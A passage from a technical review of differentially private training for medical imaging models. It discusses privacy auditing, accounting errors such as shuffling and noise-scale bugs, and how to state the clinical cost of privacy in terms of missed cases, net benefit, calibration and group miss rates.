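These lower bounds apply to a simplified version of DP-SGD. To find out whether real training with shuffled data leaks more than its stated ε allows, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, used privacy auditing, which works like this:

1. Choose a target record and a random dataset. Make two copies of the dataset, one with the target and one with a blank record in its place.
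2. Train many models, picking one of the two copies at random each time.
3. For each model, have an attacker guess which copy it trained on, and count the false positives and false negatives.
4. Take upper confidence limits α and β for the false positive and false negative rates, and calculate

ε_emp = max{ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α), 0}.

The formula rearranges the limits that an (ε, δ) pair sets on every attacker's error rates. For example, if an attacker has a false positive rate of at most 1% and a false negative rate of at most 50%, ε must be at least 3.9, because no attacker could make so few errors against a procedure with a smaller ε.

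In one test, the team trained a small network on pictures of clothing, using shuffled batches of 100. Accounting that assumed Poisson sampling gave ε = 1, but the audit found at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the audit found 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. Across the tests of ordinary shuffling, the audited ε was up to four times the stated value.

Two careless versions of shuffling were worse. At a stated ε of 0.1, the audited ε was 0.29 when the code shuffled only part of the data at a time, and 1.00 when it formed the batches first and then shuffled their order. Annamalai and colleagues found these variations in 2.6% of the public repositories of non-private training code they examined. Engineers often build private training on such code.

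The largest gaps came from tests in which the attacker could insert specially designed gradients into the training run, which an outsider could not do to a hospital. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and fairly strong attackers, but reply that DP has to hold in all settings and against the worst case. This is a good answer for the stated guarantee, because ε = 1 covers every attacker and one attack that exceeds its limit disproves it. But the tests do not show that ordinary attackers could do nearly as well, so the practical risk to patients may be much lower than the audit results suggest.

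However, a team cannot assume that an accounting mistake is harmless because real attackers are weaker than the proof allows for. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier audits that came within about 30% of the proven ε, including some in which the attacker saw only the finished model and could plant only an image, not a gradient. Chua and colleagues cite a proof that, with Poisson sampling, keeping the intermediate models secret does not in general justify a smaller ε.

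### Gradients that depend on other patients

In their 2026 vision-language study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained two private versions of their model. The accountant computed an ε of 1.99 per image for both, but the guarantee is valid for only one.

The invalid version used a standard contrastive loss, which is lower when the model scores an image as closer to its own report than to the other reports in the batch. Removing one image-report pair therefore changes the loss and gradient of every other pair.

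Clipping does not solve this problem because it limits the length of each gradient, but not how much that gradient changes when another patient's data is removed. In a batch of 128, removing one pair takes away a gradient of length at most C, and each of the other 127 gradients can change by up to 2C, so in the worst case the sum moves by 255C. The accountant's calculation is based on a maximum change of C. The real change is probably much smaller than 255C, but without a proof that it is at most C, the reported epsilon is not guaranteed. The accountant gives the same epsilon whether or not the change stays within C, because the noise, sampling rate and number of steps are the same in both cases.

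In the valid version, the team compared each pair with a fixed set of 4,096 cases from other patients. Each pair's loss then depends on that pair, the model and the fixed set, so removing one patient's image removes only one gradient. The guarantee doesn't cover the patients in the fixed set, or the data the original developers used to train the rest of the model. The valid version had a higher average AUROC than the invalid one when classifying X-rays from short text prompts (69.9% compared with 69.1%), but it found the right image for fewer of the 5,000 reports (77 compared with 108).

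Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, causes the same problem. It rescales values by their average and spread across the batch, so each patient's gradient depends on the other patients' images. It also saves running averages of these batch statistics with the model, without adding noise. For their X-ray and CT models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues replaced it with group normalisation, which uses only values from the same image.

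### Training runs that the total leaves out

An ε can be correct for the final training run and still leave out earlier runs on the same patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues chose the settings for their X-ray and CT models by comparing accuracy on validation data, though without a systematic search. They also trained the private X-ray models without rotated and flipped copies of the images because these had reduced accuracy, which they presumably learned from extra runs. The stated ε values cover only the final runs. A few choices of this kind probably reveal very little about any patient, but readers cannot calculate the total privacy loss without knowing how many trials there were.

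The privacy losses from the published X-ray results also add up, because the team trained private models at six values of ε, from 0.29 to 7.89, on the same images. If we treat each run as a release with Gaussian noise, the six together have an ε of about 10 at the same δ.

Choosing the best epoch can create a similar gap. In the vision-language study, the team trained the valid version for 150 epochs but kept the model from epoch 18, which did best on its validation measure. The team correctly reported ε for all 150 epochs, because the decision to keep that model depended on all the later ones. By the square-root rule, counting only the first 18 would have given an ε of about 0.7 instead of 1.99.

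### Noise on the wrong scale

A programming mistake can also remove most of the protection. The noise in DP-SGD needs a standard deviation of σC when added to the sum of the gradients, or σC/B when added to their average, where B is the expected batch size. Adding the smaller amount to the sum makes the noise too small by a factor of B, which is 128 for the X-ray model.

Nothing about the training run would look wrong. The model would be unusually accurate for its stated ε, which the team might take as a success, and the accountant would compute the same ε because the team would enter the same σ. Annamalai and colleagues note that bugs in DP-SGD code have severely weakened its protection and made realistic attacks possible. An audit should easily find a bug this large. If the intended noise multiplier was 1, the real one would be about 0.008, and an attacker who could see the noisy gradients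 would rarely be wrong about a record whose gradient reached the clipping limit.

### A published sampling rate that does not match

There is an unexplained mismatch between the pancreatic CT model's sampling rate and the size of its training set. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give the rate as 0.31, which they calculate by dividing 512 by 1,625, the size of the whole dataset. But the training set has only 975 scans, so an average batch of 512 would require a rate of 0.525. For the X-ray model, they divided the batch size by the number of training images.

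There are at least three possible explanations, and only one of them would make the stated ε too small.

| What may have happened | Rate in training | Rate in the accountant | Stated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code drew each scan with probability 0.31, for an average batch of about 307 | 0.31 | 0.31 | correct |
| The team used 0.525 throughout and made a slip in the article | 0.525 | 0.525 | correct |
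| The code drew batches of 512 on average, but the accountant received the lower rate | 0.525 | 0.31 | too small |

The central-limit shortcut described earlier gives an estimate of the error in the third case. Under this shortcut, μ is proportional to the sampling rate for any fixed noise level and number of steps, so the true μ would be about 1.67 times the value implied by the stated ε. At δ = 0.001, an ε of 8 would become roughly 16, and an ε of 1.06 would become about 2. For the model with a stated ε of 8, the largest share of members that an attack could find at a 10% false positive rate would rise from 79% to about 99%. The shortcut is approximate, but the error would clearly be large.

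The article does not give the noise multiplier or the number of steps for this model, so readers can't recompute ε. The team has published its code, and checking the rate the code passes to the accountant could settle the question. The discrepancy alone is not evidence that the guarantee is false.

### What an audit can and cannot show

An audit would be a poor way to resolve the CT question, because the number of trained models limits how large an ε it can detect. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the target record and 1,000 without it, and the attacker guesses correctly every time. The 95% confidence limits would still allow error rates of about 0.37%, so the audit could show only that ε is at least 5.6, which would not distinguish an ε of 8 from one of 16.

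An audit that finds an ε above the stated one is strong evidence that the guarantee is false, even if the auditor doesn't know whether the cause is shuffling, the loss function or a bug. A low result is much harder to interpret, because the procedure may leak very little or the attack may have been too weak to detect the leak.

Modi and colleagues show that the audited ε can be far below the proven ε. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual examples during training. The filter scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one record after filtering, and the proven ε stays the same. On standard benchmarks, the audited ε fell to nearly 0 with very little loss of accuracy.

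They do not present this as a guarantee. Audits usually plant an unusual record and try to detect it, but the filter removes exactly that kind of record. The filtered training may be more private than can be proved, or the available attacks may be failing to detect a leak. In medicine, the unusual records may also belong to patients with rare diseases. Modi and colleagues found only mild harm to minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples, but a rare disease may have too few patients to form a large enough group.

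A hospital that audits its model should report the result as a lower bound on ε, along with the attack it used and the number of models it trained. If that bound is higher than the proven ε, the hospital should withdraw the privacy claim until it has found the error. If the bound is lower, the proven ε is still the only guarantee the hospital can give its patients. That guarantee depends on someone having checked that the code matches the accounting.

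## How can the cost of privacy be stated in clinical terms?

The patients whose scans trained a model get the protection that ε describes, but the loss of accuracy affects the patients doctors later use the model to diagnose. Some of them will have a disease that a less accurate model misses. If a paper reports only the fall in average accuracy, a clinician cannot tell how many such patients to expect.

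### Accuracy of the X-ray and CT models

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how differential privacy affected the performance of both their models. They tested the chest X-ray model on 39,809 images for eight findings, including an enlarged heart, congestion and fluid around each lung. They tested the pancreatic CT model on 325 scans, 173 of them with cancer. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. The X-ray figures are averages over the eight findings.

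| ε | Chest X-ray AUROC | Pancreatic CT AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 83.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.54 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| 1.06 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| 2.04 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| 4.71 | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| 7.89 (X-ray), 8.0 (CT) | 87.4% | 99.3% |
| no privacy | 89.7% | 99.7% |

The team describes the X-ray result at ε = 7.89 as 97% of the AUROC without privacy. That ratio makes the result look better than it is, because random guessing would score 56%. Counting mistakes is clearer. Without privacy, the model ranks about 10.3 of every 100 pairs of diseased and healthy cases in the wrong order. This rises to 12.6 at ε = 7.89 and to 16.9 at ε = 0.29, where the model makes 64% more mistakes than it does without privacy.

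The CT model was much more sensitive to ε. Its training set was much smaller, and the X-ray model started from a network pretrained on 210,652 public chest X-rays. The CT result at ε = 8 may also be partly luck. AUROC barely changed between ε = 4.71 and ε = 7, where it was 98.4%, then rose to 99.3% at ε = 8, and the three training runs at ε = 8 varied more than those at ε = 7. The estimated loss in AUROC from private training is 0.4 percentage points at ε = 8 but 1.3 at ε = 7.

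The privacy loss varied across X-ray findings. At ε = 7.89, AUROC fell by 3.8 points for congestion but only 1.6 for fluid around the right lung. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported that the findings that were hardest to detect without privacy tended to lose the most, and that the number of examples of a finding made no difference. The first pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation of 0.44 across eight findings, which could easily arise by chance.

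AUROC fell slightly more for older patients than for younger ones. At ε = 7.89, it fell by 1.9 points for patients under 30 and by 2.7 points for those aged 80 or over. At ε = 0.29, it fell by 5.2 and 6.9 points. The drop was almost the same for men and women.

The team nevertheless concluded that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. They based this on the statistical parity difference, which they define as the accuracy in one group minus the accuracy in a comparison group. The term usually refers to a difference in how often a model gives a positive result, which is how Mohammadi and colleagues define it. For the oldest X-ray patients, the gap narrowed from −2.7 points without privacy to −1.6 at ε = 0.29. The youngest patients' advantage grew from 4.0 to 7.1 points. On the CT scans, privacy had a larger effect at small ε. Accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients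 went from 0.3 points below the comparison group to 9.5 points below at ε = 0.29. That quarter had only 79 test patients, so the estimate is rough.

### How much depends on the starting weights

These figures apply to particular models, and different starting weights can change them a great deal. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compared five sets of starting weights on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, keeping the network, the private training method and δ the same. The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets.

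| Starting weights | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained with DP | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained without DP | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% |

The four pretrained networks were within three points of each other without differential privacy, but 15 points apart at ε ≤ 1. The network pretrained on chest X-rays did better at ε ≤ 1 than the ImageNet network did at ε ≤ 9, so a hospital that starts from ImageNet weights could accept much weaker privacy and still have the worse model. The difference was largest on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. On that dataset, AUROC at ε ≤ 1 was 90.5% with chest X-ray pretraining and 59.4% with ImageNet pretraining.

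Chest X-rays used for pretraining are patient data too, and the guarantee for the hospital's own patients does not cover them. The team therefore also pretrained a network with DP, at ε = 7.93 per image. This lowered AUROC by about five points at every privacy level, but at ε ≤ 1 the network still outperformed, on all five datasets, both networks pretrained on non-medical images. The team trained each configuration only once, and gave the networks pretrained on X-rays half the learning rate of the others during private training. The lower learning rate could explain some of their advantage, though probably not a gap of 15 points.

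Privacy noise may also damage a network's final layer more than its learned image features. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, an ImageNet network had an AUROC of 74.5% at ε = 1.0 on one of the same datasets. Retraining only the final layer, with the rest of the network frozen, raised AUROC to 82.5%. The team left the privacy loss from retraining to future work, so the ε = 1.0 guarantee does not cover the retrained network.

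A cost stated for "ε = 1" therefore means little without the starting weights and the size of the training set.

### What AUROC hides

A doctor who uses a model needs a threshold above which a score counts as positive. The threshold determines the model's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Sensitivity and specificity together make up the operating point. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no clinic would use.

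A small fall in AUROC can mean a large fall in sensitivity. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow two normal curves of equal width, then at a specificity of 90%, an AUROC of 89.7% corresponds to a sensitivity of 69%, an AUROC of 87.4% to 63%, and an AUROC of 83.1% to 53%. By this rough conversion, the X-ray model's loss of 2.3 points of AUROC at ε = 7.89 would mean a loss of about 6 points of sensitivity.

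Published sensitivities alone often don't show the clinical cost of privacy, because teams choose a new threshold for each model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used Youden's criterion, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Two models can then have quite different balances between missed cases and false alarms. The pretraining study used the same criterion. For the network it pretrained with DP, average sensitivity fell only from 77.1% with ordinary training to 75.7% with training at ε ≤ 1, but specificity fell from 76.1% to 65.9%.

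To compare models at a fixed operating point, a team can:

1. choose a specificity before training, based on how many false alarms the clinic can handle;
2. find the threshold that gives each model this specificity on validation data;
3. apply the thresholds unchanged to the test patients, and report sensitivity together with the specificity that each model actually reached.

### Missed cases per 10,000 people

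The result is easier to understand as a number of people. In an invented example, a clinic tests 10,000 people, of whom 5% have the disease, and sets both models to a specificity of 90%. The ordinary model has a sensitivity of 85% and the private one 81%.

| | Ordinary model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people found | 425 | 405 |
| Diseased people missed | 75 | 95 |
| False alarms | 950 | 950 |

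The private model misses 20 more people with the disease. Under the same assumption of normal curves, AUROC would fall only from 94.9% to 93.7%. Accuracy, the share of all people the model classifies correctly, would fall from 89.75% to 89.55%. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because a model that called everyone healthy would be 95% accurate.

Most medical studies of DP still report accuracy or AUROC. Mohammadi and colleagues compiled a performance table in which 13 of the 29 rows give accuracy, 10 give AUROC, and none gives sensitivity at a fixed specificity. They conclude that performance can stay "clinically acceptable" at ε of about 10. Accuracy and AUROC can't establish that, because a clinician would need to know how many cases the model misses, which neither measure shows.

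Net benefit combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of diseased people the model flags, FP is the number of false alarms and n is the number of people tested. The decision threshold p is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would order a follow-up test. A doctor with p = 10% would accept nine false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm counts as one ninth of a found case.

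At p = 10%, the ordinary model in the example has a net benefit of 0.0319 and the private model 0.0299. The difference of 0.002 is equivalent to finding 20 fewer cases per 10,000 people with no change in false alarms. Net benefit is 0 if the clinic follows up nobody and −0.056 if it follows up everybody. If privacy rules limit the clinic to the private model or no model, using the private model still provides 94% of the ordinary model's net benefit.

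The clinic could also lower the private model's threshold until its sensitivity is back at 85%. If the scores follow normal curves, this would cause about 290 more false alarms and reduce the net benefit to 0.0287, so it would not be worthwhile at p = 10%. It would be worthwhile for a doctor with a much lower p, so papers should report net benefit over a range of plausible values of p.

### "Not significantly different" is not "as good"

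Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that the CT model's loss at ε = 8 was not statistically significant (p-value = 0.34). The data are compatible with no loss, but they may also be compatible with a serious loss, because a real loss is less likely to reach statistical significance when fewer patients are tested.

Suppose that, at some operating point, the ordinary model finds seven of the 173 cancers in the test set that the private model misses, and the private model finds three that the ordinary model misses. An exact test of this invented result gives p = 0.34. The private model's estimated sensitivity is 2.3 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.9 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

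To claim that a private model is good enough, a team has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that clinicians and patients would accept, before seeing any results. The team can call the private model non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. The invented result fails with a margin of two points of sensitivity, which means 10 more missed cases per 10,000 people at 5% prevalence.

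The test set also has to be large enough. If the models were equally good and disagreed about 6% of cancers, a team would need about 1,200 test patients with cancer for an 80% chance of meeting a two-point margin. The Munich test set had about a seventh as many.

Large test sets create the opposite problem, because even a trivial loss can be statistically significant. The X-ray model's loss was highly significant (p < 0.001), but it was measured on almost 40,000 test images. The published standard deviations don't help much in judging the loss. They are about four points for the average X-ray AUROC, while the pretraining study found a standard deviation of 0.2 points with 40,106 images from the same hospital. The larger figure probably reflects differences between the eight findings, not uncertainty about their average.

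Training is random, so a second run with the same settings gives a slightly different model. The CT team trained three models at each privacy level. The standard deviation was 0.7 points at ε = 8 and 0.2 points without privacy, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 2.0 points for the average loss of AUROC. That interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only 325 test patients. A team can account for both sources of uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients and training runs and recalculating the loss each time.

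A general claim about training at ε = 8 requires repeated runs, but a hospital that only wants to know whether one finished model is good enough can test that model on enough patients. Avoiding extra runs limits the total ε, which reaches about 22 after five runs at ε = 8 with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Calibration and missed cases by group

If a doctor acts when the predicted risk is above 10%, the model needs to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. One common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). Lower is better for both.

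Private training does not always make calibration worse. In the pretraining study, the network pretrained on chest X-rays without DP had a calibration error of 17.2% after ordinary training and 8.4% after private training at ε ≤ 1. Its Brier score also improved, although its AUROC fell by five points. Calibration may have improved because the training gave extra weight to rare findings, which inflates predicted risks, and clipping removed part of this weight.

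At ε ≤ 1, the network that started from random weights had the lowest calibration error, 5.8%, but could barely tell sick patients from healthy ones. A model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell patients apart, so a paper needs to report calibration beside sensitivity or AUROC. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A hospital can often rescale a model's scores using new data, but rescaling does not improve how they rank patients.

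The total number of missed cases also may not show which patients were missed. If 100 of the 500 diseased people in the earlier illustration are over 80, and 12 of the 20 extra missed cases are among them, the miss rate rises by 12 percentage points for the over-80s and by 2 points for everyone else. A difference in accuracy between groups would not show this clearly, because accuracy weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

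Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues checked miss rates for the CT model and found broadly the same trends as in accuracy. Small numbers limit what such a check can detect, since the youngest quarter of the test patients included only 23 people with cancer, and one more missed case would raise that group's miss rate by more than four percentage points. Teams should therefore publish the counts as well as the rates.

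They should also give the result for the worst-off group, not only the gap between groups. In the pretraining study, the randomly initialised network had the smallest gap between age groups at ε ≤ 1 because it did badly for all of them. Average AUROC in the worst-off group was 78.2% with chest X-ray pretraining and 61.3% with ImageNet pretraining. Few teams look at groups, and Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined how DP affects fairness.

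### Strokes, bleeds and deaths

A few researchers have gone beyond accuracy and estimated what happens to patients. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. The team trained models on 2,644 patients to predict the right dose from their genes, age, weight and other details. They then simulated a clinical trial:

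1. Draw a patient from a separate group of 853, and build a mathematical model of how that patient's blood responds to warfarin.
2. Give the patient a starting dose in three parallel simulations. One uses the standard fixed dose, one an ordinary prediction model and one a private model.
3. Simulate 90 days of treatment, with regular clinic visits at which a doctor adjusts the dose according to blood tests.
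4. Convert each day's clotting level into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, using published data.

The error in the predicted dose is not enough to measure how privacy protection affects patients. An overdose and an underdose cause different harms, and later visits may correct a bad starting dose before it does damage.

At ε of 5 or less, the private models generally did worse than the fixed dose, with risks up to 1.26 times as high. Benefits appeared only at ε of 20 or more. The fixed dose is an especially useful comparison because patients would get it if there were no model, and using it reveals nothing about anyone's data. The harm implied by a relative risk depends on the baseline risk. If 1% of patients on the fixed dose had a stroke, 1.26 times the risk would mean 26 more strokes per 10,000 patients.

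The harm depended more on the method than on ε. A year later, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) used the same data and simulation with a simpler technique in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*. They fitted the model in a way that limits how much one patient can change it, then added noise to the finished coefficients. Unlike the earlier method, this technique needs less noise as the number of patients grows. The models were accurate at ε = 0.1 to 0.3, and the simulated risks at small ε were much lower than in the first study. A team that had read only the first study might have wrongly concluded that private dosing models are dangerous at any reasonable ε.

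Someone who knew a patient's dose and background could guess the patient's genes more successfully with the better models. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not breach the differential privacy guarantee.

Simulating a trial takes a lot of work, and the results depend on the model of the body. A simpler option is to count the patients who would get the wrong treatment. *Striking the Perfect Balance* (2025) also used warfarin data. It compared privacy methods partly by how many patients they correctly identified as needing a low or high dose, the patients whom a fixed dose serves worst.

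### When noise changes a medical finding

Privacy noise can also affect patients through research. In *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*, Mizani, Sheikh and Banerjee (2025) studied 22,165 people with asthma in UK Biobank, a large British health study, 2,714 of whom had a severe asthma attack within a year. They calculated odds ratios for these attacks, first without DP and then with it. An odds ratio compares the odds of an attack between people with and without some characteristic, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

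| Characteristic | Odds ratio without privacy (95% interval) | Odds ratio with privacy (95% interval) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White ethnicity | 1.16 (0.97–1.39) | 1.20 (1.01–1.43) | 5 |
| Chest symptoms | 2.84 (2.51–3.21) | 2.35 (2.10–2.63) | 0.69 |
| Female sex | 1.35 (1.24–1.47) | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) | 0.25 |
| Obesity | 1.27 (1.17–1.39) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.1 |

At ε = 5, a doubtful association became statistically significant. At ε = 0.25, a real association disappeared, and at ε = 0.1, obesity seemed to protect people from attacks. Results for rare conditions were the least stable. In a smaller, matched comparison, the odds ratio for chronic kidney disease rose from 1.8 at ε = 5 to 5.3 at ε = 1.1.

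In the full group, the usual performance measures, AUROC and the Brier score, stayed close to their original values until ε fell to about 0.25. The odds ratio for chest symptoms, however, was already outside its original confidence interval at ε = 0.69. A model can therefore predict attacks about as well as before even when its odds ratios are misleading about what causes them.

The confidence intervals in the table are also too narrow. At ε = 0.1, the noise was strong enough to reverse the result for obesity, yet the interval is scarcely wider than the original in relative terms, so it evidently leaves the noise out. De Fondeville describes privacy noise as one more source of uncertainty with known properties. An analyst who includes it will get wider intervals and detect fewer real effects, and reporting both is the honest way to state the cost of privacy.

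Results also depended on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The odds ratio for recent steroid treatment fell outside its original interval at ε = 5 with one seed, but not until ε = 0.1 with another. Researchers could therefore try several seeds and publish the most convenient result. Mizani and colleagues suggest fixing the seed in the study protocol or averaging over several seeds to prevent this, but both remedies can weaken privacy. Anyone who knows the seed can recreate the noise and remove it, so the data holder would have to keep it secret. Averaging ten results at ε = 0.69 each would bring the total ε to 6.9.

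### A specimen report

The chest X-ray model of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues at ε = 7.89 is a good example for showing what a complete report would contain, because its privacy statement is fuller than most. The CT model is less suitable because its published sampling rate does not match its training set. The right-hand column lists what the main article leaves out.

| Item | Reported | Missing |
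|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | ε = 7.89 at δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ | ε at a smaller δ |
| Unit of privacy | one image | guarantee for a patient |
| Neighbouring datasets | differ in one row | explicit choice between adding or removing a row and swapping one |
| Training | DP-SGD for 150 epochs, clipping limit 1.5, sampling rate 8 × 10⁻⁴ | noise multiplier |
| Accountant | none named; Rényi DP according to Mohammadi and colleagues | name and software version |
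| Data use outside this ε | public pretraining images, choice of settings, five other private models | total privacy loss |
| Meaning of the guarantee | general explanation of ε and δ | largest share of members an attack could find |
| Test data | 39,809 images, none from patients in the training set | comparison with current practice |
| AUROC | 87.4%, against 89.7% without privacy | usable confidence interval for the loss |
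| Single findings | losses of 1.6 to 3.8 points | margin set in advance |
| Operating point | sensitivity and specificity at a threshold chosen for each model | sensitivity at a fixed specificity, missed cases, net benefit |
| Calibration | none | calibration error or Brier score |
| Patient groups | AUROC and accuracy gaps by age and sex | miss rates by age and sex |
| Training runs | no repeats mentioned for this model | variation between runs |

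The team could report most of the missing clinical measures without training new models. It could calculate sensitivity at a fixed specificity, net benefit, calibration and miss rates from the scores that the two models gave to the test images, and the noise multiplier should be in the training records. Only measuring the variation between runs would require new training.

For congestion, the line that matters most to a clinician might read: "Among 10,000 X-rays like those we tested, about 820 show congestion. At a specificity of 90%, the ordinary model misses about 355 of them and the private model misses about 425." The figure of 820 comes from the test set. The missed-case figures are only estimates from the published AUROCs, again assuming normal curves. The team could replace them with real counts and a confidence interval.
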